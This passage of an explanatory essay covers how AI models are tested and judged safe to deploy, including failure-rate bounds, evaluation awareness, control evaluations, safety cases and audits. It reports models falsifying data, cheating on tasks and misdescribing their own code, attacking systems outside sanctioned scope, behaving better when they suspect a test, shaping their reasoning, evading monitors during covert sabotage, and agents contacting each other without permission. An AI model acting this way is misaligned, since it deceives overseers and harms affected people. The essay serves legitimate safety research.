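The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Apollo ran another 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. That gives an upper bound of 0.015%, but Astra falsified data at eleven times that rate when the prompt left out the explanation. The UK's AISI found a similar effect in simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Real users write both kinds of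 instructions, and many that no tester has thought of.

Trials also need to be independent, and they may not be when testers make thousands of variations on a few ideas. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes a set of tests for extreme misbehaviour as many similar variants of three scenarios. If all the variants of a scenario succeed or fail together, the set amounts to three trials, however many times testers run it. Three trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

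Attackers' attempts are even less independent, because attackers learn from each one and tell others what works. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would get hidden malicious instructions past Astra 8.5% of the time and past GPT-5.6 Sol 27% of the time. Thousands of people can repeat one attack that works, so the average failure rate in a random sample is a poor measure of this kind of risk.

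Finally, the testers have to notice the failures. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(d × n), so missing half of them doubles it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes nearly missing some. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

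### Can researchers forecast failures they have not seen?

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test by measuring the probability that a query gets a harmful answer, not just whether a single answer is harmful. Two queries that both got harmless answers may differ greatly in that probability. The method has four steps.

1. Collect queries of one kind, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
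2. For each query, estimate the probability of a harmful answer, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line to how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a higher probability of producing a harmful answer. For large n, extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that −log Q(n) should shrink as a power of n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it halves whenever n grows tenfold. If one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, then one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 100 chance, one in 10,000 has at least a 1 in 10 chance, and one in 100,000 has at least about a 1 in 3 chance. A test of 1,000 queries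 with one answer each would probably produce no harmful answers, but a developer who extended the trend in these probabilities could still predict the risk at 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, making forecasts from small subsets, and comparing those forecasts with the remaining queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. A developer relying on a forecast that is too low could release a model that it should have held back.

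A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far more informative than a test with no failures, which only puts a ceiling of 3/n on the failure rate. But the method has drawbacks. Calculating word probabilities takes little compute but requires access that outsiders may not have. Sampling takes a lot of compute. One experiment used a million answers, 100 for each of 10,000 queries.

The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think predicting behaviour over billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, since a small error in a line fitted to ten points grows as the line is extended. They also assumed that real queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers would not adapt. They worked with 2024 models and mostly with single questions, so the method may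 not work as well for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

### What happens when a model recognises a test?

All these calculations rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. A model may mention its suspicion in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or the suspicion may appear only in its internal activity.

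OpenAI's card for Astra reports how often the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, in Apollo's tests and in a simulation where it continued real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's researchers also look at the model's internal activity, and they count only cases where the suspicion seems to have affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes their figures for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards.

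| Model | Setting | Share of cases showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's coding simulation | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same simulation | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original, real coding work | 0.76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high effort | 27.7% |
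| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 35% |

The companies count different things, so the table can't show whether Astra or Mythos is better at spotting tests. Within each setting, the newer model shows more awareness.

In the simplest case, test awareness only reduces the number of informative trials. Suppose a model identifies a random share s of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other trials are informative, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − s) × n). If the model identifies half the trials as tests, the bound doubles, and testers can compensate by running twice as many trials.

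But a model's suspicion that it is being tested varies with the scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The rate was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. If a model recognises nearly every test of the behaviour that matters most, extra trials add almost no useful evidence. Apollo, which had three days to test Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic likewise declined to publish full results from the Haiku 4.5 scenarios because it did not trust that they reflected real behaviour.

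How much awareness changes behaviour is less clear. In June, Anthropic wrote that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. peralice found a much larger effect in Fable 5.2. When peralice added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment with one task, and being told about a test differs from suspecting one. But it is the kind of measurement cheema wants from Anthropic, which reports how common awareness is but little about the direction or size of its effect on behaviour.

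Suspecting that a test is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real things for simulated ones. According to OpenAI's card, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds in earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations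 in 9 of 43 runs.

Researchers are trying several remedies, including making tests more realistic. OpenAI did this by starting from real work. When it asked another model to pick the real transcript from a pair, the model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also set aside the cases where Astra or Sol had mentioned a test. Among the rest, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion of being tested does not explain its better record, though unstated suspicion might.

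Reading a model's chain of thought may become less useful for checking whether it has detected a test. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. If a model can control what it writes that well, reasoning that never mentions a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't detect one.

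Anthropic's researchers have therefore directly measured models' unspoken awareness of being tested, and in their work on Mythos Preview they also suppressed the internal activity associated with it. If a model behaves just as well with that activity suppressed, there is more reason to trust it, provided the researchers have found the right activity to suppress. Anthropic also addresses the problem in its written guidance for Claude, under which the model may point out that it might be in a test but should act as though the consequences could be real. If training could reliably produce this behavior, awareness of being tested would no longer matter much, though researchers would still need a way to confirm that the training had worked.

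### Why test a model with and without its safeguards?

For several years, companies could justify a release by showing that a model wasn't capable of doing much harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, describes researchers preparing for that argument to fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that it would fail within a year. It clearly no longer works for hacking, since OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to base its case for releasing Astra on the model's alignment and safeguards.

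Testers then need two results, one with the safeguards and one without. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a case study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, showed what can go wrong when a company publishes only one. The researchers tested four models on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

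| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column alone makes GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, and the second alone makes o1 look about as dangerous as Gemini, although a thief would have gained more dangerous knowledge from o1. Bowen and colleagues had no access to unprotected models and chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily, so the study illustrates a method but doesn't establish how safe any of the four models was. They found that OpenAI had by then published both kinds of result for o1, while Anthropic and Google had each published one kind for their models.

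Testing a model with and without a safeguard also shows how much the safeguard reduces harm. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% when it had a written policy on when to ask for approval. The policy lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so nearly all its improvement over Sol came from the model itself.

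Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the protection these give together depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 100 dangerous requests and a filter misses 1 in 100. Together they let through 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but as many as 1 in 100 if they fail on the same requests. A disguise that gets a request past the model may well get it past the filter too. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

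Some tests of safeguards assume that the model itself is the attacker. Shlegeris compares these "control evaluations" to the precautions of a bank, which expects a few dishonest tellers and makes it hard for them to steal. In a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems, the company's researchers told Astra to do an ordinary coding task while secretly sabotaging those systems. Astra was considerably better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. It almost never evaded a very sensitive monitor that also saw its actions, but it had some success against OpenAI's production system, which has to decide which alarms are urgent enough to page a human. These results don't depend on the model being well behaved, but they do depend on it trying its best to cheat when asked, which a sandbagging model might not do.

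### Which risks can tests bound today?

How low a bound needs to be depends on how often people will use the model and how bad each failure would be. In a billion uses, 300,000 failures might be acceptable if each wasted ten minutes of someone's time, but would not be if each wiped a hospital's records.

Tests give useful bounds on the rate of failures that are fairly common, arise in ordinary work and give the model little reason to behave differently when watched. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like these, if the monitor misses nothing.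 These results are good evidence about coding at OpenAI, but the company warns against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

Tests can also support a claim that a model lacks some ability, if the model scores well below the threshold and the testers tried hard to elicit the ability. Mythos 5.2's low feasibility scores in biology are a reasonable example. The claim gets weaker as scores approach the threshold, because a better harness could then raise them above it.

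No realistic number of trials can bound the rate of very rare disasters, and forecasting helps only where the future resembles the test. Tests also can't rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet, or harm that depends on who uses a model and in what setting. Testing of groups of agents is also incomplete. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began testing whether its agents contact each other without permission. It acknowledges that its measurements don't cover agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, although it had seen such agents communicate.

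Deliberate deception is probably the hardest risk to bound, since a deceptive model would have a reason to pass the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it seems. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". The change, discussed in the same August report, reflects the company's greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

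## What research would be enough?

Testers can show that a model rarely fails or that it lacks some dangerous ability, but somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to justify deploying it. People have proposed at least five standards for this decision.

| Standard | Evidence it needs | Who judges | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed programme of tests | Scores that meet set pass marks | Whoever runs the tests | The tests go out of date or leave out a danger |
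| Capability thresholds | Proof that the model is below a danger level, or that the safeguards for that level work | Usually the developer | The developer sets vague thresholds or changes them |
| A safety case | A written argument that a particular use is safe, with evidence for each step | Independent reviewers | Reviewers approve a weak argument |
| A numerical limit on risk | Estimates of how likely and how bad each harm is | A regulator, or whoever sets the limit | The estimates are mostly guesses |
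| Broad scientific consensus | Enough research to persuade most experts | Scientists, and for some advocates the public too | Experts never agree, or nobody can tell whether they have |

A regulator could combine different standards for how much research is enough. A safety case usually includes test results, and a threshold can determine which models need a safety case. The standards differ most when the evidence is unclear. A developer that passes a fixed set of tests can deploy its model even if the tests were poor, while under a consensus standard no developer can deploy as long as experts disagree.

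### A fixed programme of tests

A standards body could give every company the same tests, so that none could pick the ones its model does well on. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

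Fixed tests are quick, and companies know in advance what they have to pass. But the tests become too easy for new models within months, and companies can train their models on them. A fixed list doesn't meet Hassabis's call for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". If the body keeps replacing the tests, it must also keep setting new pass marks, and it is hard to say whether 70% on a new hacking test is more or less alarming than 90% on the old one. A list of tests also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Passing it is a reasonable minimum requirement, but weak evidence that a very capable model is safe.

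### Capability thresholds and company frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model's developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first policy based on it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerned AI that improves AI. A model would reach it by producing an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

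Thresholds tie the amount of research required before release to how dangerous a model could be. A developer can release a weak model after a few tests but has to do much more before releasing a strong one. But somebody has to set the thresholds, and so far companies have mostly done this themselves.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without solving new scientific problems.

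The frameworks were weakest in the areas where a threshold standard most needs precision. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their ability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks succeed. Only four companies scored at least 50% for a commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the option to relax their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous system without such safeguards.

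Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and they call their benchmark aspirational. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026. A company with a low score may manage risk well in private, but outsiders could hardly have used these frameworks to predict when a company would hold a model back. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

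Thresholds may still have some effect. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) as its models reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). However, one of its models had just got into outside systems during a test, which might have led to a pause anyway. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, so when it released GPT-6 Astra the next month, rated Critical, outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards would have satisfied the old version.

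One remedy is for the government to set the thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level and independent examiners to check them. It bases the scale on how the United States already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. A common scale would stop companies from moving their own thresholds. But the agencies would still have to work out how to measure which level a model has reached, and six months is a short time to do that.

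### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases date from 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recount. Carmakers, hospitals and armed forces have since taken them up. A case has four main parts:

- The claim is a statement that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.
- The evidence includes test results, design records and reports of past incidents.
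- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones.
- Defeaters are objections that would undermine a step if they were true. The developer has to answer each one, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind has published a fairly short case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

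1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The evidence for the first premise comes from earlier research and an analysis of possible threats, and the evidence for the second comes from tests. If both premises are true, the claim follows, so anyone who objects has to show that one of them is false or unproven.

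Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, raised objections to both. Against the first, they cited cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though that is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a model with the same access could presumably do similar damage on purpose, and it wouldn't need stealth because the damage would be done before anyone noticed.

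They objected to the second premise because DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best in the tests. They considered the results moderate evidence that the model could not match top human stealth on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it could not do so in real use.

They also found gaps in the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Its case covered "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Its argument also depended on the model lacking awareness of its situation. Such awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to increase it, yet the case had no expiry date.

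DeepMind deserves credit for publishing a case precise enough to criticise. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or only as research. Their review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. A team of eight working full-time might do it in two weeks, but that would cover only one round of comments, with no time for the company to reply.

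### Could anyone write a convincing case for a dangerous model?

DeepMind argued that its model was not capable of causing the harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer must argue either that the model would not try or that the safeguards would stop it. Westover (2026) contends in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make such a case convincingly, even in theory.

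Westover criticizes a plan that would require companies to halt development until outside auditors found their safety cases convincing. Auditors would have no agreed method for judging a case, so they would have to rely on their own impressions, and companies with a great deal of money at stake would press them to approve. Westover expects that dangerous development would continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, since nobody could point to a rule the auditors had broken.

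Westover adds that even a perfect test for dangerous deployments would not be enough. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it deployed anything, and a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals or other countries to stop now. Westover would start with blunt restrictions on using AI for AI research and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

Other people close to this work share some of the diagnosis. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and finds companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to produce and publish far more evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing structured cases. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by defining a system's boundaries, operating conditions and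 uses. All three are hard to settle for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

Supporters of safety cases reasonably reply that a reviewer can reject a bad argument without knowing how to write a good one. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, reviewers should reject every such case, and the developer should wait until somebody can. The DeepMind reviewers, who worked part-time from a public document, think that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they discovered very early. Without a written case, the company would make the same judgement in private, where nobody could find the weak step.

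Safety engineers call the failure that Westover describes "paper safety", meaning a document written at the end to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think that AI companies invite this by treating the safety case as something to produce at deployment. In their field, engineers start it when development begins and update it until the system is retired. They record each hazard, what they did to remove or reduce it, and who accepted the remaining risk. British regulators expect that risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of another one would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

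The reply holds only if reviewers can withstand the pressure that follows a refusal. No release depended on the DeepMind review. If reviewers rejected the case for every dangerous model, they would in effect impose a halt, and companies would push hard for an easier standard. Westover is probably right about voluntary reviews by evaluators whom a company can send away. The reply would be much stronger if reviewers had a legal power to refuse and had to treat serious doubt as a reason to refuse, but none of the American or European schemes gives outside reviewers that power.

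OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before companies continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult. Requiring documents that fall short of a safety case is useful, but if reviewers treat them as good enough, it becomes the problem Westover is worried about.

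A company might also approve a case that nobody there really understands, especially if AI wrote much of it in a hurry. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers should have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers worked through an example with an imaginary robotics company but have not yet found out whether such tests would catch an executive who only pretended to understand the case.

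### How much can readers rely on an audit?

When a company says outsiders have reviewed its model, it could mean a three-week test or years of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, some private information, key staff | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
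| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's workings, safety cases, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

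The levels measure how confident readers can be in the auditors' findings. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards were terrible. The levels therefore do not replace the other standards, but they indicate how far readers can rely on a test result or safety case.

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. METR's ten-day review of Mythos 5.1 seems to have been at about this level. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This confirmation matters because, as *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) points out, outsiders currently cannot make it themselves. For some software, by contrast, anyone can check that the published version is the one people are running.

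Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even a cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois's law counts as large. Skilled auditors and secure ways of sharing information are probably harder to find than money.

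### A numerical limit on risk

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A regulator could set a maximum, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model causes a disaster killing 1,000 people. This would make the standard explicit, and anyone could see if the regulator later weakened it.

None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had stated a limit in this form. At least three of them, xAI, OpenAI and Magic, stated part of one by giving rough numbers for how bad an outcome would have to be. xAI set the level at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI set it at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the three said how likely such an outcome would have to be for the company to hold a model back.

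Multiplying probability by severity stops being useful for extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would push the product over any limit. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the probability alone, but would still need a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

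### Broad scientific consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the project and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will carry it out safely and keep the system under control. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if it lasted until there was a convincing, scientific way of bounding the risks.

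A consensus standard would be hard for one company to manipulate and would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The signatories also require public support, recognising that scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for everyone else. In polling released with the Statement, about two in three American adults thought superintelligence should not be created at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

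Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that the Statement gave no details of how a ban would work. Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of shared opinion can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a regulator would need the details. It would have to decide who counts as an expert, when many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. It would also have to decide how much agreement is enough. If 85% of experts thought a system was safe and 15% expected it to kill everyone, most people would probably not call that a consensus to proceed. Even experts who agree can be wrong, particularly about a system unlike any they have studied.

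### One model under five standards

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron to the public. Testers gave it 10,000 realistic tasks and saw no serious failures, such as wiping a customer's data. With its safeguards off, Heron saves a trained biologist about a quarter of the time needed for a dangerous project, but it cannot guide a beginner through one. Its safeguards block most dangerous requests. In 15% of the trials, Heron wrote that it might be in a test.

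Heron would probably pass a fixed programme of tests. If the highest permitted rate of serious failure is 0.1%, 10,000 clean trials are more than enough, since they show that the rate is below about 0.03%. Discarding the 15% of trials in which Heron suspected a test raises this upper limit only to 0.035%. But if customers gave Heron 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.035% would still mean up to 35,000 serious failures daily, so whether Heron passes depends heavily on who chose the pass mark.

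Under capability thresholds, the decision depends on how the threshold is worded. Heron is below a threshold that refers to helping beginners, so the company could release it with ordinary safeguards. It may be above one that refers to "meaningful uplift" for experts. The company would then have to show that its safeguards were strong enough, and saying that they block "most" dangerous requests would be a poor answer.

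Reviewers of a safety case should reject the claim that Heron is safe for public release. Heron does help attackers, so the company cannot argue that it is incapable of doing so and would have to rely on safeguards that sometimes fail. The 15% is also an unanswered objection to any argument that Heron behaves well because it is aligned. Reviewers might accept a narrower claim, such as that Heron is safe for vetted hospitals to use for scheduling if somebody checks the logs.

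A numerical limit on expected deaths would not settle whether to allow Heron's release. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and a successful one kills 1,000 people. If Heron raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, it adds 100 expected deaths a year (20 × 0.005 × 1,000). If it raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.015%, it adds one. A limit of ten extra deaths a year would bar Heron under the first assumption and allow it under the second, but the testers measured time saved, which doesn't show whether either assumption is right.

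The Statement on Superintelligence would not stop Heron, which is nowhere near superintelligent. If a regulator applied the same standard to ordinary models, Heron would probably fail, because experts disagree about how far to trust test results from a model that sometimes recognises when it is being tested.

Running a million trials instead of 10,000 would hardly change these verdicts. It would make Heron's pass on the fixed tests more convincing, but the reviewers would still have the same objections and the regulator would still not know how much Heron helps attackers. The company would learn more from a study in which biologists attempt a harmless version of the whole project with and without Heron, or from tests of whether Heron behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being tested.

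### How regulators judge drugs and aircraft

People who want stricter rules for AI often point to medicines and aircraft, which companies cannot sell without a regulator's approval. The comparison is useful because regulators in both fields rely on more than tests, though that may not be why people make it.

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal studies, then trials in dozens of people, then hundreds, and usually up to a few thousand. In the largest trials, researchers typically assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Heron's testers had an upper limit below 1 in 1,000.

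Regulators can approve a drug on such evidence because the approval covers only stated illnesses and doses, and the pill stays the same unless the manufacturer changes it, which requires permission if the change is important. Side effects mostly harm the person who took the drug, and doctors can report them and stop the treatment. Patients may act differently because they know they are in a trial, but the trial does not change the drug itself. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, its developer can change it weekly, it can harm people who never used it, and it may detect that it is being tested. AI researchers can still use comparison groups by giving a model to a random half of their volunteers.

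For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would require one aircraft to fly for some 340,000 years without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate of the whole from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers also rely on design rules, inspections and decades of accident investigations. As Feakins and colleagues put it, aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

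AI developers cannot do this calculation yet. A neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, and a second copy of a model would help little as a backup, because both copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Developers also lack a long record of similar systems, since each generation can do things the last one could not.

Some of the practices that make flying safe do not depend on any of this. AI companies could investigate every serious incident, record who approved each risk and give safety staff the authority to stop a release. Stelling and colleagues found the best existing practice in governance, where the combined score was 75%. The median company scored only 20%, and companies could close much of that gap now.

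### Questions that researchers would have to answer

Applying these standards with confidence would require better answers to several questions. Some are partly political, but research would help answer all of them.

- Which harms count, and how much risk is acceptable? A British parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), puts this first in its list of gaps in regulation. Ziosi and colleagues also treat setting criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk as open problems.
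- How well does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use? Researchers could make predictions from tests of older models and compare them with what those models went on to do.
- How much does a model's help raise an attacker's chance of success? Time saved on one step says little about this if another step is the real obstacle.
- How can testers tell whether a model that recognises tests would behave the same way outside them?
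- How often do a model and its safeguards fail on the same requests, and how often do many copies of a model make the same mistake at once?
- Which changes should cancel an earlier approval? A new tool or a relaxed filter can matter more than a new version number.
- Would two teams of reviewers reach the same verdict on the same model? Researchers could find out by giving several teams a safety case with serious flaws deliberately planted in it, and counting how many of the flaws each team finds.

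## Can the research be finished without deploying the system?

Several of these questions are about what happens when people use a model, and the obvious way to answer them is to let people use it. Some critics of waiting think it is the only way. Testers try the situations they can think of, but the public will find others, connect the model to software the testers never saw, and turn to it when they are lonely, rushed or intending harm. If some of the evidence comes only from deployment, no developer could obey a rule to finish the research first. Such a rule would keep safe systems out of use along with dangerous ones, and researchers would never learn which systems were safe.

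People who make this objection may be claiming any of three things:

1. Researchers need the system to exist, because they can't study something nobody has built.
2. Researchers need some people to use it for real work, such as the developer's staff or a group of volunteers.
3. Researchers need the developer to release it widely.

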